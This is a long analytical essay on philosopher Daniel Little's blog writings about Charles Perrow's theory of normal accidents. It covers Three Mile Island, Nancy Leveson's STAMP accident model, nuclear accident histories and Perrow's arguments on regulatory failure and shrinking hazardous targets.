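# Daniel Little on Charles Perrow's Theory of Normal Accidents

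## Perrow's theory of normal accidents, 1979 to 1999

Daniel Little is a philosopher of social science at the University of Michigan-Dearborn who has written the blog Understanding Society since 2007. He lists the causes of large technological disasters among the blog's topics, and he thinks philosophers need to engage seriously with working social researchers to understand the social world better. He has often returned to the work on accidents of Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organisations at Stony Brook and later at Yale. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) that in some technologies no amount of care can rule out a serious accident.

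Perrow came to the subject through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He had worked largely on bureaucracy and power before he wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the President's Commission that investigated it. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalled quickly deciding that the important factors were how the plant's parts could affect each other and how fast trouble moved between them, rather than power.

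### Complexity and coupling

A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow calls the opposite *linear*. The steps of a production line are linear, even in a factory as complicated as one that builds fighter planes. The link between a crane and the boiler beneath it is also linear, because the crane operator can see exactly what will happen if the load falls, even though nobody intends it to.

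Perrow illustrates this in *Normal Accidents* with a tanker accident. The Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room. The oil evaporated there and exploded. The tank and the engine room were close together but had no planned connection, and the crew had no way of knowing that a slight impact had linked them.

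In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists proximity of this kind as one of eight features under complexity. Another is the common-mode connection, where one component serves several others and its failure affects all of them at once. In complex systems, subsystems are also interconnected, feedback loops run between them, and the controls interact. Staff and materials are hard to substitute. Operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect readings, and nobody fully understands some of the processes. Many of these features exist because they save money. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another burns less fuel, but this also ties the two stages together.

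A system is *tightly coupled* when there is little slack or delay between its parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to make the product. The system has little spare equipment and few extra supplies or staff. Designers have to plan any buffers, backups or substitutes in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

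Both properties come in degrees. Linear interactions predominate everywhere, and Dick Piccard, in his review *Normal Accidents* (2011), puts the difference between a system that is especially prone to Perrow's kind of accident and one that is not at perhaps 90 per cent linear against 99. Perrow sets the two properties against each other on a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
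|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a failure is easy to understand, but nobody can isolate it | Nuclear plant: failures interact out of sight and spread fast |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office: the work is simple and a backlog can wait | University: surprises are common, but another teacher or dean can step in |

Perrow placed the systems by judgement rather than measurement, though he later welcomed a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both variables for chemical plants and supported the theory. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible.

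### Three Mile Island

In a reactor of the Three Mile Island type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core in a closed primary loop. That loop passes the heat to a secondary loop, whose steam drives the turbine. Four things went wrong in the first thirteen seconds, in the sequence that Piccard takes from Perrow's book:

1. The pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water leaked from a seal and set off a false control signal. Heat no longer left the primary loop.
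2. Emergency pumps started up, but they pushed against two valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have given this away, and the operators took eight minutes to find out.
3. Pressure rose in the primary loop and a relief valve opened, as it should. Then it stuck open. Over the next 140 minutes some 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, about a third of the total.
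4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. The light registered the command to close and not the position of the valve.

Perrow holds that the operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. If only the main pumps had failed, the emergency pumps would have taken over. Closed valves on the emergency line do no harm while the main pumps run. A light that shows only the command sent to a valve misleads nobody as long as the valve responds correctly. The same kind of valve that stuck had already failed in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was running at about nine per cent of capacity. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, reports that the staff there found and bypassed the fault before the core was damaged.

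At Three Mile Island the operators did not know that they were losing coolant. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they had to infer it from the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water below and steam above. The steam cushions the pipes against shocks. The pressurizer was filling up, which suggested too much water, but pressure in the core was falling, which suggested too little. Pumps had begun to inject cold water at high pressure. The operators had been trained to avoid a pressurizer full of water, because without the steam cushion a shock could burst the pipes. They followed their training and cut the injection back, which was the wrong thing to do. Meanwhile so many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and the computer printout ran up to an hour and a half late. Over half of the core melted. Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived about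 two hours into the accident with saving the rest.

Little's post *High reliability organizations* (2019) singles out a line from the book, "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argues that the operators had to decide about the injection before anyone could know which kind of accident they were in, and that their decision became a mistake only because of the outcome. He calls such mistakes "retrospective errors". He adds that experts at Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's builder, had been debating whether to tell operators to keep the injection on. After the accident, the company told operators to keep it on. Some months later another plant followed the new instructions, with dangerous results, and the next revision partly restored the old ones.

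Perrow presents the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island as mainly blaming the operators, and he quotes it calling their actions the major cause. But the Commission also wrote that the charge of operator error, though true, did not explain the fundamental causes. Perrow and the Commission therefore disagreed less about blame than his article suggests. They disagreed more about the remedy, because Perrow did not believe that better training, equipment and management could prevent the next such accident.

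An obvious objection is that people had foreseen this accident. An engineer at another utility had described nearly the same sequence in a report that reached the regulator in 1977. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox drew the right lesson from Davis-Besse, but the company did not act on their memo for months. The relief valve had also been leaking for weeks. Perrow answers that American utilities were filing about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that a memo stands out as a warning only after the accident it described. This is a good answer about warnings in general, but it is less convincing for a memo that followed a real accident with the same kind of valve and the same operator response, and it does not excuse the leak.

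### In what sense inevitable

Perrow's theory depends on a distinction between two kinds of accident. In a *component failure accident*, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence", as when a dam cracks and everyone understands what follows. A *system accident*, or normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with the failure of some part, but component failure accidents are far more common. Piccard gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants, which report roughly 3,000 events a year. A tenth of these are serious enough to count as accidents, and 5 or 10 per cent of those accidents are system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor.

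Perrow's explanation of why engineers can't eliminate the remainder starts from the premise that no design, equipment, procedure, operator, supply or environment is perfect. Designers protect against the failures they can foresee, but failures also combine, and there are soon too many combinations for anyone to foresee. Operators testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves make 499,500 pairs, not counting larger combinations or those involving pumps and people. Most of these pairs are harmless, but nobody can check them all, and the industry trained its operators on accidents with a single main cause. Sooner or later some combination that nobody considered will get past the safeguards, and if the system is tightly coupled, the damage will spread before anyone understands it.

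"Normal" therefore describes the system, not how often accidents happen. As Perrow puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The argument doesn't give an accident rate. When Perrow predicted in 1981 that American plants would have about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents within five years, he took the number from the industry's record, which already held at least sixteen. The argument also doesn't show that a system accident will be a catastrophe, which takes additional bad luck, such as an unfavorable wind and a nearby town that gets no warning. *Accidents, Normal* cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the potential to be as deadly as the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands in 1984, but none of the 17 met the other conditions for a catastrophe.

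Perrow later narrowed the category a good deal. In December 2012 he wrote that neither Chernobyl in 1986 nor Fukushima in 2011 was a normal accident, because a normal accident happens where "everyone tries very hard to play safe". Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had just admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, trained its workers poorly and evaded regulations. He thought management failure caused the disaster, and complexity and coupling made it worse. A year earlier, Perrow (2011) had named Fukushima as the kind of disaster that normal accidents cause, so TEPCO's admissions may well have changed his mind. He had already said that Bhopal, the Challenger disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents.

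The most famous disasters of the period are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl came in two years, but by his own account it did not happen in the way his theory describes. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful example if the test is that everyone tried hard, since *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have done so. Perrow says in the same passage that an accident of this kind would have come eventually even if they had tried, and on that reading Three Mile Island still counts. This counterfactual claim is reasonable, but much harder to check against the record of any particular accident.

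### Safety devices, control and policy

If failures were independent, backups would solve most of the problem. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand attempts would both fail only once in a million. That calculation fails when the pumps share a common-mode connection, as at Three Mile Island, where closed valves made both emergency pumps useless at once. Every added device is also one more part that can fail and interact with the rest. The Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan lost part of its core because a piece of zirconium sheet, added late as a safety measure and missing from the blueprints, tore loose and blocked the coolant. People also change their behavior in response to safety devices. Jason Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, highlights the book's account of radar at sea, which encouraged ships to speed through fog where they had once slowed or stopped. Perrow grants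 that backups and good training prevent many accidents, but he argues that they cannot eliminate system accidents and sometimes cause new ones.

Complexity and tight coupling call for conflicting forms of organisation. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that only the people close to them can understand, so those people need the freedom to use their own judgement. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so someone with a view of the whole has to set the right responses in advance, and operators have to follow them exactly. A dam can be run centrally and a university can leave control to its departments, but a nuclear plant needs both arrangements at once. Perrow thought combining them was difficult and perhaps impossible, and he found that managers of risky systems usually erred towards central control. A rival school, which studies high reliability organisations,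 puts more trust in training and in safety goals at every level.

That leaves the question of which systems to keep. Perrow ranks them by their potential for catastrophe, from component failures as well as system accidents, and by the cost of doing without them. Piccard summarises the three verdicts:

- **Abandon** nuclear power and nuclear weapons, where the potential is high and the alternatives are cheap.
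- **Restrict** some marine transport and DNA research, which society is unlikely to give up but could make less risky with considerable effort.
- **Tolerate and improve** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

Chernobyl and Fukushima support the verdict on nuclear power, even though Perrow denies that they were normal accidents, because the ranking counts both kinds of accident. The verdict depends just as much on the cost of alternatives. In 1981 Perrow noted that nuclear plants supplied about 12 per cent of American electricity, while other kinds of plant had more than twice that much capacity idle outside peak hours. These figures describe one country at one time, and different figures could move nuclear power to another group.

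In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow is somewhat milder and allows that engineers may eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable. For dangerous systems that stay in use, he recommends making operators pay the full cost of accidents, running smaller plants, moving them away from cities, and separating parts that don't need to be together, such as reactors and the spent fuel pools on top of them. Reducing the harm that any one failure can do became the main theme of his book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007).

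## Little on what causes accidents, 2008 to 2018

In a short March 2008 post, *Explaining technology failure*, Little wrote that people usually explain a disaster by a faulty design, an operator's mistake, or a series of mishaps that would each have been harmless alone. Sociologists have added that the root causes often lie in defects in the organisations that design, use or control the technology, and Little cites *Normal Accidents* for this.

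His first example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather made the O-rings in its booster rockets brittle. Besides the apparent design fault, Little considers how NASA came to launch after engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned against launching in the cold. Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, blamed poor communication of the evidence. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, blamed engineers' deference to the people deciding on the launch. Little doesn't choose between them, since both explanations concern how NASA made decisions.

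In 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal released toxic gas over the crowded city. Little follows a case study by Paul Shrivastava, who traced the disaster to persistent failures in training and supervising the operators. Little adds, without giving details, that social and political factors also contributed to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

Little concludes that technology systems are also social systems, so their failures almost always have a social side, and sociologists can therefore help to explain how a complex technology might fail. His most important conclusion is that designing a safe system takes sociologists and organisational theorists as well as engineers, in hospitals as much as in aviation or nuclear power. He ends by calling for a "sociology of safety".

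### Organisations as causes

This is a plausible account of Challenger and Bhopal, but it differs from Perrow's theory that even a well-run organisation can have a system accident.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains how far this sets Perrow apart from other researchers. From the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner treated disasters as failures of foresight, in which an organisation overlooks warnings that could have prevented the disaster. Most later work followed him. There is no such warning before a normal accident, because the small faults that cause it also occur all the time in a working plant.

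Little's 2008 post fits Turner's approach. It uses the phrase "normal accidents" only as the title of Perrow's book, so it doesn't misapply the term, but it omits the claim the term stands for. Both of its main examples are disasters that Perrow attributes to large, avoidable mistakes. Little even counts a series of individually harmless mishaps, which is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident, among the familiar explanations that sociologists have improved on.

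There is still a good case for citing Perrow as Little does. Downer notes that only a fairly small part of *Normal Accidents* is about normal accidents in the strict sense. Perrow also writes at length about bad management. In *Accidents, Normal* he gives three reasons why preventable accidents keep happening in dangerous systems:

- Managers push for production, which multiplies the small failures that can interact.
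- Investigators tend to blame operators, so companies retrain them and leave their working conditions alone.
- The public bears much of the cost of accidents. Perrow describes a reinsurance company that cut its property inspectors and took on riskier properties because it was earning more from trading currencies with the premiums.

Others have read the theory just as broadly. A notice of *Normal Accidents* in *Technology Review* in March 2000 said that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger had perfectly confirmed Perrow's warnings.

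Little also had a philosophical reason to stress organisations. In *Organizational failure as a meso cause* (2012) he defends explanations at the "meso" level, between individuals and society as a whole. He takes his main example from a book by Eliot Cohen and John Gooch on military failure. In 1942 German submarines sank American ships off the east coast almost at will, although the British had already developed effective methods against them and the US Navy knew about these. Cohen and Gooch blame the Navy's organisation more than any commander. Britain had a structure that got intelligence quickly to the people who could act on it, and the Navy would have had to change substantially to copy it.

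In *Mechanisms according to analytical sociology* (2017), Little used this to argue against a rival school, analytical sociology, which holds that a social explanation has to work through the actions of individuals. He grants that organisations depend on individuals but denies that every explanation must therefore go down to that level. He says the rule would exclude ordinary explanations such as "Organizational failures cause major accidents", for which he again cites *Normal Accidents*.

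Whether an organisation is badly run or merely complex makes little difference to this argument, because in both cases the cause is a property of the organisation and not of any one person. Perrow could agree on this point, since he describes complexity as a dimension of organisational structure. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a company can correct bad training, but if Perrow is right, doing so will not remove the risk of a system accident.

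The sociologist Andrew Hopkins takes the organisational approach further than Little does. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that even Perrow's main example was not a normal accident and that management failures readily explain it. The leaking relief valve and the neglected memo at Babcock and Wilcox support his argument. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that attempts to expand the theory with organisational sociology and the concept of power replace it instead. If he is right, Little's 2008 post cites Perrow in support of a competing theory.

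### Leveson's accident model

Little's interest in safety engineering brought him closer to the part of Perrow's work that he had left out. In *System safety engineering* (2014), he introduced the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system and differs from reliability. A part is reliable if it performs as its designers specified, but a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Little discussed her work again in July 2016 in *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, where he quotes heavily from her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004).

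One accident in Leveson's paper happened at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to the reactor. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed these instructions. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

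The software and the other components all worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson calls this a system accident. She credits Perrow with the term, but he used it for accidents that combine several failures, while she also uses it for accidents without any.

Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from *constraints*, the conditions a system must meet to stay safe. At the English reactor, cooling water had to be flowing whenever catalyst went in, so the software should always have opened the water valve first. At Bhopal, the chemical MIC must never touch water. An accident happens when the system fails to enforce a constraint, and the investigator must find out why it failed.

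*Control loops* enforce the safety constraints. A controller, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process works and what state it is in, and feedback to keep that model up to date. Leveson thinks system accidents most often happen because the model no longer matches the process. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators had a goal and working pumps, but their instruments gave them false information about the reactor.

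The loops are stacked in *levels of control*, from the legislature through regulators and company managers to the operators and the machinery. Each level sets constraints on the one below and needs reports back from it. Leveson applies this to Challenger. The O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint, but failed. NASA's flight reviews also did not deal properly with evidence of O-ring damage on earlier flights or with engineers' warnings about the cold. STAMP therefore covers both the seal, which Little had treated in 2008 as a surface cause, and the decision to launch, which he had treated as a deeper one.

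Leveson developed the model because she was dissatisfied with explanations that trace an accident back through a chain of events. An investigator can always go back one step further, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they reach a person they can hold responsible.

Investigators also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use the Rozo approach and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer matched this to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations of how the first event led to the second, including a pilot who didn't check the new course, a chart that didn't match the computer's database, poor training by the airline, and the lack of an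 international standard for such databases. Each explanation is complete, but an airline that acted on only one would leave the other problems in place.

Leveson calls safety an *emergent* property and says such properties are irreducible. An engineer can't tell whether a valve is safe by examining the valve alone, because its safety depends on the plant around it. Little points out that she nevertheless explains safety by the way the parts interact. Her position is therefore close to that of the social theorist Dave Elder-Vass. He defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and the parts lack, but that depends on how the parts fit together. This seems right, and Little thinks of organisations the same way.

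He also comments that accident analysis seems well suited to Bayesian methods, which start from an estimate of a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. An analyst may have good data on how often a pump fails, but only an expert's judgement of how likely a train driver under pressure to keep to the timetable is to pay less attention to track warnings. Bayesian methods can combine the two in one calculation.

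Little doesn't mention that Leveson's paper is pessimistic about a closely related idea, extending the usual probabilistic risk assessment to management and software. She writes that attempts to do this have been disappointing and lead to a dead end. She objects that these methods calculate the probability of failures, and at the English reactor no part failed. Bayesian methods can include interactions as well as failures, so Little's suggestion still applies to interactions that somebody has thought of, but it doesn't help with the unforeseen ones that worried Perrow.

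### Mahaffey's nuclear accidents

In February 2018 Little reviewed James Mahaffey's history *Atomic Accidents* in a post called *Nuclear accidents*. Besides the famous meltdowns, Mahaffey refers to hundreds of lesser-known accidents at reactors, laboratories and weapons plants, most of which harmed few people. He also counts 65 documented incidents between 1945 and 1989 in which the United States lost, damaged or destroyed one of its own nuclear weapons, though none caused a nuclear explosion.

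Little finds several recurring causes in these stories. One is that workers didn't understand the material they were handling. Whether a fissionable liquid starts a runaway chain reaction depends on the shape of its container as well as the amount. The risk is higher in a rounder container than in a long thin one because fewer neutrons escape through the walls and more split other atoms. Workers who treated moving the liquid as ordinary plumbing sometimes set off a reaction that produced a flash of blue light and a burst of heat and radioactive material.

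Experts caused trouble by trusting themselves to solve reactor problems as they went along. Mahaffey tells of an operator at the NRX reactor in Canada who noticed some untidy valve handles and turned them all to face the same way.

Little's example of bad supervision is Chernobyl. The operators refused to raise the reactor's power because it was against the rules. Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, cursed and threatened them until one, afraid of losing his job, began pulling out control rods. Soon 205 of the 211 rods were all the way out. A computer readout then indicated that the reactor should be shut down immediately, but Dyatlov told the operators to carry on. Little connects this with a wider problem, that political and business leaders demand results without understanding the technical details. Political and business interests also encourage secrecy after an accident, as at Fukushima,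 where he finds that officials deliberately understated the danger.

Little writes that the frequency of all these accidents is alarming and that they are "indeed 'normal accidents'". Here he does use Perrow's term, but apparently to mean that the accidents are common, which is not what Perrow means by "normal".

The three individual cases Little lists as examples are also a poor fit. In 1958 a crew member on a bomber over Mars Bluff, South Carolina, accidentally pulled the emergency release handle, and an atomic bomb fell out. Perrow would call this a component failure accident, because it was one mistake with an entirely predictable result. In 1954 fallout from a hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat that had no part in the system. The 1966 meltdown at the Fermi reactor, which involved a loose piece of safety equipment, fits best of the three.

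The causes Little lists are also mostly failures of training, supervision and honesty. The exception is the counter-intuitive physics of fission, which fits Perrow's theory because he counts limited understanding of a process as a feature of complex systems. A more charitable reading is that so many accidents in such different places show that accidents are built into nuclear work, which would be much closer to Perrow's view. But to support that reading, Little would need cases in which the training and supervision were good, and he says that Mahaffey's main aim is not to explain the accidents.

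### System flaws and organisational dysfunction

Seven months later, in *System safety*, Little distinguished flaws in a system from dysfunction in the organisation that runs it, a distinction his earlier posts had lacked. A well-designed process makes accidents inherently less likely. Its designers identify the main sources of harm, build in protection against them, and try to anticipate cases in which several subsystems each work correctly but together cause a disaster.

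He illustrates the difference with unintended criticality, a chain reaction that starts because someone has brought too much radioactive material together. A plant might store a radioactive solution in several containers, each safe by itself. If a worker puts two of them side by side, neutrons from one can enter the other and a chain reaction may begin.

The plant can treat this as an organisational problem by training workers to keep the containers apart, writing a procedure and appointing supervisors to check that everyone follows it. This protects the plant only as long as the training and checks continue, and Leveson reports that workers under time pressure hardly ever follow written instructions exactly. The plant can instead use containers that cannot come close together, for example because each sits inside a wide rigid frame. An untrained worker in a hurry can then put them anywhere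 without starting a reaction. Little thinks such designs can make unintended criticality "virtually impossible".

The example shows why the distinction is useful, though the frames protect against only this one route to an accident. A worker could still pour the solution into a vessel of the wrong shape, as in some of Mahaffey's cases, and the designers would have to deal with that separately. The hazard is also a known one with a simple cause. Little gives no example in this post of subsystems that each work correctly but together cause a disaster, which is the kind of system flaw closest to Perrow's concern. He could have used the English chemical reactor, or a case he imagined in 2014, in which a single minor collision on a motorway full of self-driving cars that all respond to one another might grow into a huge pile-up.

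Little observes that Leveson mixes the two kinds of cause. Her account of Bhopal lists gauges that were out of service, faulty alarms, safety audits that brought no adequate response, and cost-cutting that reduced maintenance and staff. She concludes that the worker whose mistake set off the leak was almost irrelevant, because by then any slight error at the plant would have led to a major accident. The problems she lists are nearly all organisational dysfunctions. Little reserves the phrase "system safety in the narrow or technical sense" for Leveson's work on design faults and interactions between components.

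In practice the two can be hard to separate. In *Technology lock-in accidents* (March 2018), Little argued that the American nuclear industry settled on light water reactors and the regulator then wrote its licensing rules around them, which shut out a molten salt design he considers much safer. The flaw is in the reactor, but organisations kept it in use.

The distinction corrects the main fault of the 2008 post, because it allows for an accident at a plant with good training and honest managers. It also allows Bhopal and the English reactor to have different kinds of cause. It still falls short of Perrow's view, since a "flaw" sounds like something a better designer would have removed, and Perrow thought there were some dangerous interactions that any designer would miss. In this post Little still names Perrow among the researchers who revealed the organisational background of accidents,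 and does not connect him with system flaws.

Little soon moved closer to Perrow's view. In *System effects*, published in October 2018, he defined a system accident as one caused largely by how a system is organised and configured rather than by the properties of its units. In *Sources of technology failure*, from May 2023, he listed system failures and organisational dysfunctions as separate categories and cited Perrow under system failures.

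## Little on The Next Catastrophe and failed regulation, 2011 to 2019

*Sources of technology failure* also lists regulatory dysfunctions among its categories, a subject Little had already discussed in several posts on Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe*. Perrow published the book in 2007, two years after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and updated it in 2011 with a preface on the financial crisis, the BP oil spill and global warming. He argues that American governments and companies will never protect the public well enough from disasters, so the country should also limit how much damage a disaster can do.

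### Shrinking the targets

Little reviewed *The Next Catastrophe* in February 2011, in the Understanding Society post *Thinking about disaster*. Perrow treats natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks together because the damage from each depends on how many people and how much dangerous material are in the affected area. Little explains that nobody can change the weather or the physics of nuclear power, but people can take precautions now to reduce later harm.

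In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow traces the country's vulnerability to three kinds of concentration. Companies keep large amounts of hazardous material in one place, people crowd into risky areas, and a few corporations hold a great deal of economic and political power. He thinks the concentration of power makes the physical dangers worse, because powerful companies win deregulation that lets them build up larger hazards, often close to cities.

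New Orleans had many people, dangerous infrastructure and poorly protected toxic materials on flood-prone land. Little stresses that people had foreseen the disaster and that governments and companies did almost nothing afterwards to reduce future flooding. Perrow suggests that the city, home to about 450,000 people before the storm, could have been a third of that size and much easier to defend and evacuate.

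Another of Perrow's examples is chlorine, which American railways carry through cities in 90-ton tank cars. He estimates that a release caused by a tornado, an accident or a bomb could endanger up to seven million people. He also blames concentration in the electricity industry for poor management of the power grid. In 2003 that poor management let sagging lines touch some trees in Ohio, which blacked out the Northeast, and a massive failure in winter could kill people.

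Governments usually try to prevent disasters, limit the damage with building codes and evacuation plans, and send help afterwards. Perrow wants them to continue but expects them to fall short. In a passage that Little quotes from the final chapter, Perrow attributes an "inevitable inadequacy" to the limits of formal organisations, and an avoidable one to the failure to shrink the targets. Little reports several ways to shrink them:

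- Companies would disperse hazardous materials and keep them away from cities.
- Networks of small firms would replace some large corporations, since a smaller organisation can do less harm when it fails.
- Owners in flood and earthquake zones would have to buy insurance at a price that reflects the real risk.

A review in American Scientist (2008) objected that Perrow ignores why people and industry are concentrated, and that spreading them out only moves the risk elsewhere. The insurance proposal partly answers this objection. Perrow says that subsidised insurance and federal rebuilding money encourage people to settle on dangerous coasts, and an owner who had to pay the full price would have a reason to build somewhere else.

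He can answer the rest better for some hazards than for others. If a company divides a large store of chlorine among ten towns, a leak somewhere may well become more likely, but no single leak can be as big. Perrow would count this as a gain, because he assumes that some failures will happen and wants to limit the worst of them. A family that moves from a flood plain to a fire-prone forest gains much less.

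The review also criticises Perrow for relying heavily on newspapers and for factual errors, such as confusing North and South Carolina in his account of Hurricane Hugo. These errors weaken his history of the federal response to disasters more than his case for smaller targets.

Little returned to the theme in July 2014 in *Kathleen Tierney on disaster and resilience*. Tierney, who directed the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado, uses "resilience" for a community's ability to cope with a disaster and recover from it. Little points out that resilience is not the opposite of risk, because two cities can face the same chance of an earthquake but the more fragile one will suffer more damage and recover less well. Tierney's example of fragility is the very tall building, which might survive an earthquake in San Francisco but leave its occupants stranded a hundred floors up without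 light or lifts. Little credits Perrow with the same advice about resilience, and a smaller target does also limit the harm once prevention has failed.

### Why American agencies fail

In *Regulatory thrombosis* (July 2012), Little turned to the book's discussion of government agencies. Perrow examines the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. Little finds the ineptitude "staggering" and has the impression that a gifted group of high school seniors could have responded better to Hurricane Katrina.

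A major reason he gives is regulatory capture, in which agencies come to serve the industries they should oversee. Energy companies pressed Congress and the NRC to let private firms guard nuclear plants. In mock attacks on numerous plants, the guards knew the timing and form of each attack in advance, yet half of the attacks succeeded. Perrow describes how a dozen determined attackers could disable the cooling of a plant's spent fuel and release radiation affecting millions of people within 50 miles. These results are good evidence of poor security, but Little does not compare private guards with government ones, so the tests only weakly support the claim that privatisation caused it.

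Congress also weakened the Department of Homeland Security. Committee chairs refused to give up their oversight of the agencies that went into it. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow 2006) cites a count of 88 congressional committees and subcommittees with some responsibility for combating terrorism. Senators from small states defended a formula that gave their states far more security money per head. Little writes that California received roughly 13 per cent as much per head as Vermont or Wyoming.

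Perrow's article gives a less extreme ratio, with California receiving $14 a head, about a quarter of what Vermont ($54) and Wyoming ($61) received. The formula divided 40 per cent of the money equally among the states, and the administration distributed the rest by population rather than risk. The police chief of Douglas, Wyoming, a town of 5,238 people, received a $50,000 mobile command centre. In December 2004 the department partly corrected the imbalance by giving more money to large cities. Little doesn't mention this correction and writes about the skewed funding in the present tense.

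Little also blames the campaign against government regulation since the Reagan years. He thinks nuclear power, chemical plants and air travel are too dangerous to leave to self-regulation and need independent regulators with enough money and staff.

Overall, Little attributes the failures to "specifics of the US political system rather than general defects of large organizations". Corporations have so much influence over Congress and the president that agencies cannot concentrate on the most serious risks. He cites France and Germany as strong democracies that regulate dangerous industries and plan for disasters much better. He also understands Perrow to consider the French nuclear system safer and better protected against attack than the American one.

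Little then suggests that nuclear power is too risky to tolerate. He calls this a reasonable conclusion from Perrow's accounts of near-disasters at Indian Point in New York and Davis-Besse in Ohio, but it doesn't follow easily from his own diagnosis. If American politics is at fault, the near-disasters are evidence against nuclear power under American regulation, and France might reasonably keep its reactors. To reject nuclear power everywhere, Little would need something like Perrow's earlier argument that even a well-run plant can have a system accident.

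Perrow still held the general view. Ben Wisner, an adviser to a United Nations University institute, had complained in *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (Times Higher Education, 2007) that *The Next Catastrophe* no longer called for abandoning complex, tightly coupled systems. But in 2012 Perrow wrote that existing nuclear plants could not be decentralised and should be abandoned.

### Perrow's final chapter

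Much of what Perrow wrote supports Little's reading. Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, quotes Perrow's prediction in the final chapter that "our flawed electoral system" will compromise every attempt to reduce vulnerability. Members of Congress need large sums for campaign advertising, and industries that want weak regulation can supply the money. Perrow thinks public financing of campaigns, or at least serious limits on spending, is probably the most important reform.

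FEMA's history also suggests that size alone does not explain why large agencies fail. In Perrow's account, FEMA was a model agency in the mid-1990s and became dysfunctional in 2001, under a new president.

But the chapter also makes a general argument about organisations. Its title is *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, and its subtitle lists organisational, executive and regulatory failure. According to American Scientist, the failures Perrow describes include workers and managers who don't do their jobs and executives who knowingly make harmful choices. These can happen in any country. In 2011, Little had quoted Perrow's remark about the limits of formal organisations. Even in the passage about the Department of Homeland Security that Little quotes in 2012, Perrow writes that outsiders have misused the department, as with "all organizations".

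Perrow's opening chapter connects his political argument to his general one. He calls the failure of organisations inevitable and stresses that people can always use an organisation for purposes other than its official ones. Regulation and representative government should keep this in check. They have not done so in the United States, but he says this "can be changed". Better politics would therefore improve the agencies, but not enough to make them dependable.

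Little captures the political part of Perrow's argument but plays down the part about organisations. He reports in the same post that Perrow doesn't expect stronger agencies to be enough to prevent major catastrophes. If American politics were the whole problem, reforming it would be enough, and there would be much less need to shrink the targets.

The comparison with France and Germany cannot settle this, because a country can regulate better than the United States and still not regulate well enough. Little's post on Tierney also gives a counterexample to the idea that regulatory capture is peculiarly American. Tierney describes how the nuclear industry in Japan, which is also a democracy, obtained siting decisions and safety rules that served its interests. Government and industry won over local communities with promises of jobs and support for schools, then put several reactors on the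 same site, partly to avoid having to persuade other communities.

In *Risky business*, his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Lewis Branscomb found a difficulty in Perrow's position. If executives have other priorities, organisations perform poorly and governments fail to regulate, it is hard to see who will shrink the targets. The objection is serious, but shrinking a target is less demanding than running it safely. A large chemical store next to a city needs careful management every day for decades, while moving it takes one successful decision, and the benefit lasts even if the management later becomes careless. Perrow still has to explain how anyone would get that decision past the industry. His main answer is campaign finance reform, which would have to pass the same Congress that has failed to regulate the industry.

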